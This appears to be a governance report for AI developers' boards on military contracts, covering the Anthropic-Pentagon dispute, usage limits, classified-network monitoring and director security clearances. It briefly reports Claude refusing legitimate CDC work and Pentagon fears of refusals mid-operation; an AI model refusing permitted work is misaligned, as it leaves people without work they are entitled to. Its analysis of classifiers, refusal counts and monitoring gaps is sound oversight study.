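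GSA announced the final version of the clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", which changes contract terms before formal rulemaking. That rulemaking is still to come, so the text could change again. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the final clause still overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service. The clause could therefore override a developer's policy on work within the contract's scope, even without the words "any lawful". The developer's lawyers should compare the final license with the June draft to check whether any removed terms have returned in different wording.

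GSA's retreat does not change Hegseth's order, which covers the Pentagon's own contracts. The GSA clause also does not automatically apply to agreements that the Pentagon negotiates outside the standard procurement rules, as it did with the frontier developers.

### A use that the law allows and the policy forbids

Suppose a military counterintelligence office buys phone location data from a broker. It wants a model to find everyone who regularly spends time near three bases and work out where they live. Most of these people are Americans. The office's lawyers conclude that this is legal. That assumption is realistic because the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought location data and did not think it needed a warrant to search it.

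The developer's usage policy forbids tracking people without their consent. The developer's contract with the Pentagon takes precedence over its policies, allows use for all lawful purposes and contains no other limit on surveillance.

The contract overrides the policy, so the office may run the search. If the developer cut off the service in protest, it would probably breach the contract. The policy still binds commercial customers, so a private detective who tried the same search could lose access.

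Selling through an integrator would not change the result. The integrator might have accepted the developer's usage policy and then promised the agency any lawful use. The developer would have a claim against the integrator, but that claim would not stop the search.

OpenAI's March wording would probably reverse the result, because it specifically bans deliberate tracking of US persons with purchased data, and courts usually give a specific limit priority over a general permission. The office might reply that it was looking for foreign spies and tracked Americans only by accident, but that claim would be hard to maintain if it had asked for everyone's home address. A new law against buying such data would also reverse the result, because the contract permits only lawful uses.

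A director could have found the problem before signature by asking a few questions.

- Which uses does our policy forbid that the law allows today? Company lawyers can draft most of this list from public documents, without a security clearance. It is the best measure of what the company gives up by signing.
- Which document wins if they conflict, and is the answer the same in our integrators' and cloud hosts' contracts?
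- Does each limit refer to a fixed version of a law or policy, or does it follow later changes?
- Who decides whether a use is lawful? If the agency's lawyers do, will anyone at the company see their reasoning?
- Can we stop the service during a dispute? OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. Under the standard terms for ordinary federal purchases, a contractor must keep working until the dispute is over, and an agreement outside the rulebook could go either way.
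- Is this the text we will actually sign, attachments included, and will our public statements still be true afterward?

The first question alone would have brought location tracking to the board's attention. The directors could then have asked for a ban on it, or accepted that use and told managers to stop advertising a limit that no longer applied to the Pentagon.

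## What a developer can see once its model runs on a classified network

A developer can enforce a contractual limit only if it learns that the customer has crossed it. Anthropic has had almost no way to learn this on classified networks. OpenAI says its arrangement lets it check for violations.

### From a prompt to the developer

Suppose an analyst using Palantir's software asks Claude to summarize a group's intercepted messages. Information about the request would have to pass through five steps to reach Anthropic's directors.

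1. The analyst types the request. Palantir's software typically adds instructions and documents, then sends everything to the model. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*. (LLMs are large language models.)

2. Claude Gov answers. A monitoring safeguard gives the prompt a risk score and records it, but cannot block the request or change the answer.

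3. Somebody keeps the scores, and probably the prompts too, since government systems normally log what users do. Anthropic cannot read the scores, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. The court did not say who can, or whether anyone does.

4. A person with access notices a worrying pattern and decides that the developer should know.

5. An official approves an unclassified summary, and Anthropic's managers pass it to the board.

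The monitoring chain ends once the system has recorded the score. The Pentagon sends Anthropic feedback and requests, but there is no public sign that it regularly reports how people use the model. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court in April, states that the company "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". A classifier is a program that sorts prompts or answers into categories, such as harmless and suspicious, and a probe looks for similar signs in the model's internal activity.

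Part of the obstacle is technical. According to AIChief, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described a system that is run by a contractor and "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks. An official could still take last month's number of high-risk prompts out on paper. The Pentagon would have to agree to release the number, and a contract could require it to. A board should therefore not accept "the network is classified" as a full explanation for hearing nothing.

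Anthropic's account is unusually solid evidence about a classified system. Anthropic had a reason to stress how little it can see, because the government had accused it of being a potential saboteur. But the government had just as strong a reason to prove the opposite, and it dropped the argument that Anthropic could reach a model already in use.

The developer's limited view of a classified network also undercuts some of Anthropic's reassurances. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the company's limits had obstructed a military operation, but he was poorly placed to know. After the Venezuela raid, a spokesperson said that every use of Claude must comply with the usage policies and added, "We work closely with our partners to ensure compliance," according to Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*. On a classified network,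 Anthropic could get its partners to accept the policy and could ask them questions, which falls well short of ensuring compliance. A director who saw the statement in draft should have asked what it meant.

### OpenAI's stated design

OpenAI described a different arrangement in February 2026. Its model runs only in the cloud, inside a "safety stack" of filters and monitors that OpenAI operates. The company runs and updates the classifiers. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says the setup will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

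For that to be true, the classifiers have to cover all the traffic, and their results have to reach someone at OpenAI who knows enough about the mission to judge a flagged request and is able to act on it. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement who reads the results, how many cleared researchers there are, whether they review live prompts or occasional samples, or whether a classifier can block a request in the middle of an operation. The contract's blacked-out section on system oversight may answer some of these questions.

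The "cloud" here has to consist of computers approved for secrets, not OpenAI's ordinary servers, so the classifier results are probably secret too. Only cleared employees, a minority of the company, could read them. If the design works as described, the information would reach those employees but still not the board. That is better than having it stay on the customer's network, because a cleared employee can at least question the customer.

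The table compares what each developer would probably learn about five uses. The OpenAI column takes the company's description at face value.

| Use | Claude Gov through Palantir | OpenAI's stated design |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst openly asks for a file on a named American protester | The safeguard may record a high score, which Anthropic can't read | A classifier may flag the request, and cleared staff may see the flag |
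| An agency searches purchased phone locations that carry no names | The score is probably low, and Anthropic can't read it | The classifier may miss it, because the data looks like any other list of coordinates |
| A commander relies on the model's summary to choose a target | Anthropic learns nothing | Cleared staff may know, if they work with that command |
| Other software passes the model's answer to a weapon | Anthropic learns nothing | OpenAI probably learns nothing, unless its engineers helped connect the two |
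| The agency moves the work to another company's model | Anthropic learns nothing about the use | OpenAI learns nothing about the use |

Classifiers have trouble with military work because a prompt seldom shows its purpose. A request to translate a phone call looks much the same whether the caller is a foreign spy or a student in Ohio. The difference may lie in who the caller is, how the agency got the recording and what legal authority it had, none of which has to appear in the prompt.

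OpenAI's description is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, warned in March that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. A supplier that updates classifiers on a working system has more continuing access than Anthropic ever had. Michael has also said that he wants to give every developer "the same exact terms" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’ when defense leaders realized how*). The Pentagon may tolerate such access from suppliers it trusts, or OpenAI's access may be narrower than it sounds, and OpenAI's directors should know which is true.

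### Venezuela and Iran

Two days before the US attack on Iran, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) confirmed that the Pentagon used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System has included Claude since late 2024, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Maven runs on Amazon's cloud. These facts do not establish that Claude was used in any particular operation.

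US special operations forces captured Nicolás Maduro on January 3. According to Scientific American, The Wall Street Journal later reported that they had used Claude through Palantir. The Journal did not name its sources, and Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation. Michael came closest to confirming the report when he said on a podcast in March that Anthropic had asked Palantir after the raid whether its AI had played a part. Ma quotes him as asking, in reaction, "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight. His worry would make little sense if Claude had played no role in the raid, but he did not describe the role.

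The two sides disagree about how Anthropic learned of it, though nobody has claimed that the Pentagon volunteered the information. In Michael's version, Anthropic asked Palantir, and Palantir alerted the Pentagon. Mathews reported that Anthropic says it has not discussed specific operations with any partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Both accounts could be roughly true if an Anthropic executive brought up the raid during a technical conversation. The court could not tell whether the executive whose comment Michael held against the company was worried about law, ethics or Claude's reliability, and there is no public evidence that the executive got an answer. But the two sides must have discussed the use in some form by the time Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to it.

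The bombing of Iran began hours after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reported that two unnamed sources had separately confirmed the military was using Claude, but that the Pentagon had not said exactly how. Fortune (2026) wrote in early March that the Pentagon had confirmed Claude was key to preparing the strike. That sentence neither names nor quotes an official, which weakens what would otherwise be the strongest confirmation available. A week later, Karp said on television only that Palantir's products "are integrated with Anthropic", according to Bloomberg's *Palantir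 Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Three unnamed people also told reporters that Maven was ranking targets in real time, according to a summary by OODA Loop. But the 1,000 figure is for Maven as a whole, which includes a good deal of software besides Claude. The Arms Control Association reports that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations. For any one of the 1,000 targets, the public doesn't know whether Claude proposed it, moved it up a list, summarized a report about it or played no part.

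A director reading all this could be nearly certain that Claude was running inside Maven during the Iran war, and fairly confident that it helped with targeting. Its use in Venezuela is likely, though its tasks there are unknown. The director could not say whether either operation broke Anthropic's two remaining limits. The reports describe people choosing targets with the help of software. That is probably not lethal autonomous warfare, but it depends on how closely those people checked the software's suggestions, which no public source covers.

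### Evidence that could still reach a board

The Pentagon tests each new Claude model with prompts that imitate the work it has in mind, so a list of test topics would indicate the intended uses before the first mission. A developer could ask for the topic headings with the details removed. A board could learn a lot from headings such as "translation" and "target selection", but the list would not include uses that someone thinks of later.

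A developer would learn more from requests for exceptions. In a court declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic would have learned from each call about the uses it cared about most. Michael took this as a demand to approve operations, a role Anthropic denies seeking, and a commander would understandably not want to phone a vendor during an attack. A written notice a month afterward would give the company much of the same information without giving it a veto. The agency would still have to recognize that it needed an exception.

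#### Customer attestations

An attestation is a signed statement from the agency or the integrator that it has kept to the contract. It takes little effort to produce and need not contain any secrets. Karp gave an informal version in March when he told Mathews that the Pentagon was not using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and, to his knowledge, had no plans to. He was vouching for the conduct of one of Palantir's biggest customers.

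An official who signs a statement about how the model is used may honestly read "surveillance" more narrowly than the developer does. If the contract allows any lawful use, the signature means only that the agency's lawyers approved. A board would learn more from a statement that lists the kinds of use and describes what the signer checked. A vague statement still has some value, because someone had to ask the question and someone had to sign the answer.

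#### Counts of flagged and refused requests

Claude Gov's risk scores could yield monthly totals that reveal nothing about any mission. The Pentagon sometimes chooses to publish comparable figures. In June, for example, it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported.

However, the total number of flagged prompts is a poor measure of misuse, because violations are probably rare. Suppose users send a million prompts a month and 100 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else would produce 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. If violations doubled, the total would rise from 10,089 to 10,178, an increase of less than 1 percent and too small for a director to notice. The total becomes useful only if someone with a security clearance reads a sample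 of the flagged prompts and reports what share were real violations. Even then, it leaves out violations that look harmless to the classifier.

The number of refusals is hard to interpret. It falls if users make fewer improper requests, but also if they learn to rephrase them or if the developer trains the model to refuse less. A model trained for "minimal refusal rates", the disputed contract wording that The Intercept reported, would have a low count whatever its users asked for.

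Customer feedback has a similar bias. Anthropic heard about the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's trouble with Claude because the model had refused legitimate work, but an agency has no reason to complain when the model does something the developer would have forbidden. Anthropic told the court that its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. That feedback does not show whether their use complied with Anthropic's rules.

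#### Inspector general findings

The Pentagon and the main intelligence agencies each have an inspector general, an internal watchdog with access to classified records who reports to the agency's head and to Congress. They can read the logs that a developer can't and sometimes publish unclassified findings. In 2013, for example, the National Security Agency's inspector general told a senator about 12 cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused surveillance systems, some of them to spy on romantic partners.

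That letter covered ten years, which suggests how late such findings can arrive. An inspector general also checks whether the agency followed the law and its own rules, so a report might omit a use that was legal but broke the developer's policy. A published report might not name the model either. The reports' value also depends on the office's independence, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A developer's lawyers should still read these reports, since they are among the few sources that neither the company nor the program's managers write.

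#### Reports from cleared staff

An employee who works inside the agency, as OpenAI's engineers do, can understand what a prompt was for, which no count or classifier can show. When a model is supplied through Palantir, Palantir's staff are closest to the work. Mathews notes that Palantir has an ethics hotline for its employees. A developer could ask its integrators to pass on any complaint that involves its model.

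Embedded engineers see their own project but perhaps not neighboring ones. Because their job is to help the customer succeed, a questionable request can look to them like an ordinary task. A board would do better to hear from a cleared safety researcher who reports outside the sales organization, and to ask the same three questions every quarter: whether the researcher saw the logs they asked for, whether the customer denied them access to anything, and whether they have a concern they can't describe in the meeting.

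Secrecy rules may allow no more than a yes to the last question. That answer would give the directors a reason to send someone with the right clearance to find out more, but on its own it is probably too vague to count as a red flag, like the regulator's notices in the 2026 Boeing case.

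## Security clearances and what directors may be told

A board can follow up a classified concern only through people the government has cleared to hear it. Most directors of a contractor don't need clearance if the board passes a resolution stating that they will not see classified information.

### Who must hold a clearance

eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) contains the rules for contractors. (eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations, and the manual is Part 117 of Title 32.) A company needs a facility clearance before it can receive classified information, and each person who sees the information needs a personal clearance. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees contractors for the Pentagon.

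A company can't apply for its own facility clearance. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, an agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company. The company must also exist under US law, have a record of lawful conduct and be reasonably free of foreign influence.

Three of the company's officials must hold clearances, although one person may fill more than one of the posts. A facility security officer runs the protective measures, and another official watches for insider threats. The third, the senior management official, has ultimate authority over the facility and must "remain fully informed" of its classified operations. At a small developer, this could well be the chief executive. The duty covers the company's own classified work, so it gives the official no right to learn what an agency does with a model after delivery.

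The manual also covers anyone with direct or indirect authority to influence the company's management or its classified contracts, which includes directors. DCSA can require a director to get a clearance or let the company exclude the director from classified information.

### The exclusion resolution

The board excludes a director by passing a formal resolution and sending the government a copy. Using the manual's wording, the board affirms that the director "will not require, will not have" access to classified information and is in no position to "adversely affect" the company's policies or practices in performing classified contracts. A resolution can exclude a parent company in the same way, which matters for a developer that belongs to a larger group.

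The second affirmation is awkward for a board that wants to control its company's limits on military use. A director who votes on an exception for offensive cyber operations helps set policy for classified work. The company's lawyers would answer that deciding what to sell is different from performing a contract, and they would probably be right, since a board keeps its power over the business even when some of its members are excluded from classified information. But an agency in a dispute with the company could cite the resolution against directors who had voted to stop a classified project.

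Clearing every director instead would be difficult. The manual requires contractors to request as few clearances as they can and forbids them to build up a "cache" of cleared employees. A director who is not a US citizen can get only limited access, in rare cases, and never to Top Secret or intelligence information.

### Need to know and special access programs

A cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. An authorized holder of the information decides whether that need exists. The manual ties the need to "tasks or services essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract". An engineer who maintains the model qualifies easily. A director who wants to check the customer's conduct has a weaker case, because supervising a contract is different from performing it. The company would have to argue that it can't perform the contract responsibly without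 oversight.

Some classified information has controls beyond the usual rules for Top Secret. A special access program restricts a particularly sensitive subject to people approved for that program. Sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, works in a similar way. A contractor can request access to either, but the government decides who gets it.

The existence of a special access program can be secret, so a director with a Top Secret clearance might not know that the company takes part in one. If the director asks the security officer whether the company has any programs the board can't hear about, the officer may not be allowed to answer. The Pentagon can also remove a special access program from DCSA's oversight, so a clean DCSA inspection may not cover it.

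### Companies with foreign owners

The government applies extra measures when a foreign owner could use its power over a company to obtain classified information or interfere with classified work. These measures become stricter as the owner gains power over the board.

| Measure | When the government may use it | Effect on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign owner can't elect a director | Directors identify the owner and its shares, and certify every year that it has no access to secrets |
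| Security control agreement | The owner may have a board seat but doesn't control the company | At least one outside director must be a cleared US citizen |
| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | The owner keeps a voice on the board but not a majority; Top Secret work generally needs a finding that access is consistent with US national security interests |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The owner gives up its votes | Cleared US citizens join the board and vote the owner's shares; the owner may keep a say on matters such as a merger or bankruptcy |

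Every company under one of these agreements or trusts must also have a government security committee, a permanent committee of the board. Its members are the cleared outsiders and any cleared directors who are also officers. They make sure that the company protects classified information and that violations are investigated and reported. DCSA meets with them at least once a year. The committee has no duty to ask how an agency uses the product, but its existence shows that the government will clear outside directors and deal with them directly when that serves its own security.

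No leading US developer is publicly known to have a special security agreement or a proxy agreement. A foreign investor would struggle to control Anthropic, because a trust elects most of its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to give a company set up by the founders 50.1 percent of the votes for the remaining seats just before the initial public offering closes. Elon Musk, a US citizen, elects a majority of the board at SpaceX, which owns xAI, as SpaceX's *S-1/A* explains. SoftBank of Japan is a large investor in OpenAI but is not known to have a seat on its board. A foreign developer such as France's Mistral would face stricter measures if it wanted a cleared American subsidiary.

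A developer could be under the mildest measure without the public knowing. *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, a guide from ISI Defense, which serves defense contractors, describes a more detailed form of the board resolution as DCSA's most common remedy for foreign influence.

Directors who sign such a resolution need to know who owns the company, because they can't certify that a foreign owner has no access to secrets if they don't know the owner exists. Ownership can be hard to establish. *Before SpaceX IPO, investors in China secretly acquired stakes* (Elliott and Kaplan, 2026) revealed that one earlier investor had ties to Chinese military contractors, which came out only after a court fight. ProPublica's *Chinese Investor With Military Links Secretly Acquired SpaceX IPO Stake* (2026) reports that an entity linked to Qatar's royal family also took a stake. Neither investor is known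 to have gained any power over SpaceX.

### How defense contractors organize their boards

Lockheed Martin, the largest US defense contractor, has a separate board committee oversee its classified work. Its *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026), as amended in October, requires at least three independent directors with suitable clearances, one of whom must also sit on the audit committee. The committee meets at least twice a year, partly without managers present.

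The committee reviews the strategy, operations and finances of classified business, along with internal controls and any program that exposes the company to material financial risk. It also reviews the security of staff, networks and suppliers, and the results of government inspections. It assesses how artificial intelligence and other new technologies affect classified programs.

Under its charter, Lockheed's committee reports every action it takes to the full board at the next meeting, "subject at all times to security classification level". The full board can generally revise those actions, but it can hardly do so when classification may keep directors from hearing about them. Access to some programs is also scarce, according to the charter. Lockheed will request access when the committee needs it, but members have no duty to maintain it continuously.

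The charter doesn't mention whether customers use Lockheed's products lawfully or within limits set by the company. That makes sense for a company that sells fighter jets, because their purpose is obvious. If an AI developer copied the charter, its committee would be well informed about costs and leaks but would have no instruction to ask about surveillance.

Cubic's *Classified Business Oversight Committee* is a slightly better template on this point. The committee at Cubic, a smaller defense and transportation company, reviews classified programs that involve "special operational or reputational risks". A developer's limits on military use would fit that description. But up to a third of the committee's members can be executives, and its charter describes clearances only as possibly "necessary or desirable". A developer would do better to combine the subjects Cubic's committee reviews with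 Lockheed's membership rules, and to explicitly add the customer's use of the model to those subjects.

### What is public about AI developers

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency after 18 months of vetting. The company's limits on military use were in force at the time, and the Pentagon did not then treat them as a security risk.

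To get its clearance under the manual, Anthropic must have had cleared officials in the three required posts, and DCSA must have required each director to be either cleared or excluded, at least temporarily. No one has said publicly which directors were cleared and which were excluded, or whether Anthropic kept the clearance after the Pentagon's break with the company in February.

Some members of developers' governing bodies have national security backgrounds. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, joined Anthropic's trust. According to Anthropic, he had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board.

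Neither background proves a current clearance. Officials generally lose access when they leave government, and a new employer has to show that they need it again. Fontaine is also a trustee rather than a director, so even with a clearance he might have no need to know about a particular contract. But a developer's silence about its clearances is weak evidence that it has none, because companies are not allowed to use a facility clearance in advertising or promotion.

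No frontier developer is known to have a board committee devoted to classified work. Microsoft's committee of independent directors covers national security among other subjects, but its members' clearances are not public.

### Two cleared directors and five others

Suppose a developer has seven directors. Two hold Top Secret clearances and form a committee for classified work, and the board has excluded the other five from that work. A cleared safety researcher working alongside an intelligence agency notices that the agency is running the model on Americans' messages and doubts that any court order covers this.

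#### Who may know

The researcher can't assume that the two directors may hear this, even though their clearances are high enough. Information about intelligence methods is usually compartmented, so the agency must also have admitted them to the program. If it refuses, the committee is little better off than the rest of the board. A developer should therefore ask for the directors' access before signing the contract, when the agency still wants something from the company.

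Assume the agency did admit them. The table shows roughly what each group could then learn.

| Information | The two cleared directors | The other five |
|---|---|---|
| The contract's existence, general subject and value | Yes | Yes, unless the agency has classified them |
| The committee has a serious concern about government work | Yes | Usually, in wording the security officer has checked |
| What the agency did with the messages | Yes | No |
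| A cleared lawyer's advice that staff should stop the work | Yes | Perhaps, if the advice alone doesn't reveal the secret |
| The lawyer's reasons | Yes | No, if they describe the use |
| The existence of a different, secret program | Only if the agency has admitted them to it | No |

The two directors must also avoid hints. "We recommend withdrawing our staff from one project" is probably safe. Calling it "the Maryland project" and citing the wiretap laws could reveal most of the secret to the other five, since the National Security Agency has its headquarters in Maryland.

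#### Whether the five may vote

The manual does not take away an excluded director's vote. Unless the board has delegated the decision, withdrawing the staff takes four of seven votes, so the two cleared directors need support from at least two colleagues who can't hear their reasons. Those colleagues can lawfully rely on the committee in good faith, but a skeptical director might reasonably refuse to give up a valuable contract on so little information.

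The board could instead delegate the decision in advance. Delaware law allows a committee to exercise most of the board's powers, so the board could authorize the two directors to suspend staff work or end a classified contract. The other directors would then be handing a major decision to people they can't effectively supervise. A committee of two can also deadlock, which is a good reason to have three members, as Lockheed does.

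As a compromise, all seven directors could approve an unclassified rule before any trouble starts. The rule could require the company to withdraw its staff if the committee reports a credible doubt about legality, and to keep them out until a cleared lawyer has reviewed the work. The five uncleared directors would have voted on the principle with full information, and the two cleared directors would only have to report that the condition had been met. The company's lawyers should make sure the contract permits the withdrawal, because otherwise the rule would commit the company to a breach.

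#### Where a cleared director can take the concern

The two directors can start with the company's security officer and a lawyer with the right access, then go to the agency's contracting officer or general counsel, who may know of a legal authority that the researcher didn't. If the answer is unconvincing, the agency's inspector general is usually the safest next step. The manual bars a contractor from giving one agency's secrets to another without permission, so the directors should not simply call the Justice Department.

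A 1998 law lets an intelligence contractor's employee report an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law, to an inspector general and eventually to the intelligence committees of Congress. Policy disagreements don't qualify, so a use that only broke the developer's usage policy wouldn't either. An outside director may not count as an employee protected by the law, so the researcher would have the clearer right to use it. The directors could offer to pay for a cleared lawyer to help the researcher.

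Other reporting channels cover less than they appear to. The manual refers to government hotlines where contractors' staff can report "security irregularities and infractions", but surveillance of doubtful legality may not count as either if it is kept properly secret. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, takes complaints about how the clearance program is run, so it would be a place to protest an unreasonable exclusion but not an illegal search.

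Directors may not disclose classified facts to a newspaper, the stockholders or a court without the government's permission. Even a lawyer hired only to defend the company in a lawsuit needs the agency's authorization to receive them. A director who resigns in protest is still bound by the nondisclosure agreement and can't publish the reason if it is classified.

### Are cleared directors too close to the customer?

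The easiest people to clear are those who have recently worked for the government, and they may be reluctant to challenge it. Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 2019, joined Lockheed's board in 2020 and later chaired its classified committee, according to Fintool's *Joseph Dunford*. The committee's current chair, Heather Wilson, is a former Air Force secretary, and another member, John Aquilino, is a retired admiral who commanded US forces in the Pacific.

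Cleared directors also depend on the customer for their access, which an agency head can limit or revoke. A director who asks too many questions might be denied access to the next program. Cleared directors hear the agency's case in detail, while people who might object don't know about the program.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that someone who has run an intelligence agency knows how its lawyers interpret a surveillance statute and can tell a thorough legal review from a hasty one. Nakasone would probably be the OpenAI director best able to understand a National Security Agency program, if he had access to it, but he would also be judging an institution he led for almost six years. A board that relied on him alone would have no way to tell whether his judgment reflected his expertise or his ties to the agency.

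However, the role does not require government service. The other two members of Lockheed's committee, John Donovan and Patricia Yarrington, made their careers at AT&T and Chevron. Clearing such people may take longer, so a developer should start the process before it needs them.

A remedy could borrow from the foreign-ownership rules, which require outside directors under a special security agreement to be "completely disinterested individuals" with no earlier involvement with the company or its foreign owner. The government requires this because it doubts that people with ties to the owner would keep government secrets from the owner. It has no similar rule about ties to the agency that buys the product, and no reason to want one. A developer could adopt its own rule that at least one cleared director, preferably the committee chair, must never have worked for a customer agency. The full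 board should choose that director, because managers who want the contract have reason to prefer someone the customer likes.

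## Government pressure on a company's limits: the Anthropic case

Anthropic's directors could follow, without security clearances, the dispute over which the company lost its Pentagon business, because the demand, the deadline and the threats were unclassified. The government later filed its whole record of the decision on a public court docket. The directors' main difficulty was judging threats of very different severity in very little time.

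### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

In July 2025, Anthropic reached a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The next month, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026.

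The dispute began in the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses", well before Hegseth made that demand his general policy. The talks narrowed to Anthropic's two remaining bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei defended the two bans on different grounds. He wrote that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. His objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models might remove that objection, but they would make the surveillance problem worse. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

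By January both sides were arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against democracies abusing AI, and the press quoted Hegseth as rejecting models "that won't allow you to fight wars". When they met on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He did not call the models unsafe. He said other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and then set his three-day deadline.

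Amodei publicly refused on February 26. Trump announced his government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the 5 p.m. deadline, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

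Michael finished a four-page memo justifying the designation afterward, on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He would hardly have been finishing a contract with Anthropic if he had truly feared sabotage by the company.

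### The government's levers

#### Canceling contracts

Judge Rita Lin of the district court accepted that the Pentagon needs little justification to stop buying from a company. The main limit is the Constitution, which bars the government from ending even an ordinary contract to punish a contractor for speaking about public affairs.

Trump's order extended the cutoff to agencies that had no part in the dispute. Lin found that nine agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, acted unlawfully when they cut Anthropic off. But she rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had no power to give the order.

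#### Exclusion under 10 U.S.C. 3252

Congress passed this law in 2010 because it feared that hostile parties would plant malicious code in military systems. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons, whether the supplier sells directly or as a subcontractor. It does not cover other agencies or a defense contractor's unrelated business.

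The secretary must determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available before making the designation, and must tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth's letters to Congress discussed no alternatives. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. Judge Lin suspended the designation with a preliminary injunction on March 26 and struck it down on August 27.

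The designation had already disrupted other companies. Technology trade groups told Lin in the Industry Trade Associations' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that the designation imposed significant compliance burdens. For example, some members had used Claude to help create products they were already selling to the government, and had no clear guidance on what to do about those products.

#### Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713

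This provision is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers information technology more broadly, and the heads of other agencies can use it too. It lets an agency refuse to deal with a supplier and forbid its contractors to use that supplier in their work for the agency. The D.C. Circuit upheld Hegseth's use of it in September, so this exclusion remains in force.

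The Anthropic security ruling may affect more of contractors' work than it legally covers. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses Claude for both military and commercial work may find it easier to drop Claude than to prove it has kept the two uses separate.

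#### The ban on doing business with Anthropic

In his February 27 post, Hegseth also told every company that does business with the military to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a Pentagon contractor, from selling computing power to Anthropic. It was the most dangerous of the measures because a developer cannot run its models without computing power.

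The ban also had no legal basis. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized it, and argued that the post therefore had no legal effect. Lin disagreed, partly because the Pentagon could enforce the ban by quietly denying contracts to companies that ignored it. She issued an injunction 27 days after the post. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with fears and doubts about working with it.

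#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defense orders and fill them ahead of other work. Hegseth threatened to use it to get Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, but never did. Lin pointed out that the threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, days before Hegseth declared the company a danger.

It is unclear whether an order would have survived a legal challenge. Federal rules let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government would have replied that an emergency law can't depend on a seller's terms of sale. Because Anthropic's two limits were only contractual, the order would have had to override a few sentences in a contract, a much smaller step than forcing the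 company to retrain Claude.

An order would have had two advantages for the directors. The act gives companies some protection from liability when they comply, and a board that had fought the order and lost could truthfully have told customers and staff that it had no choice.

#### Export controls

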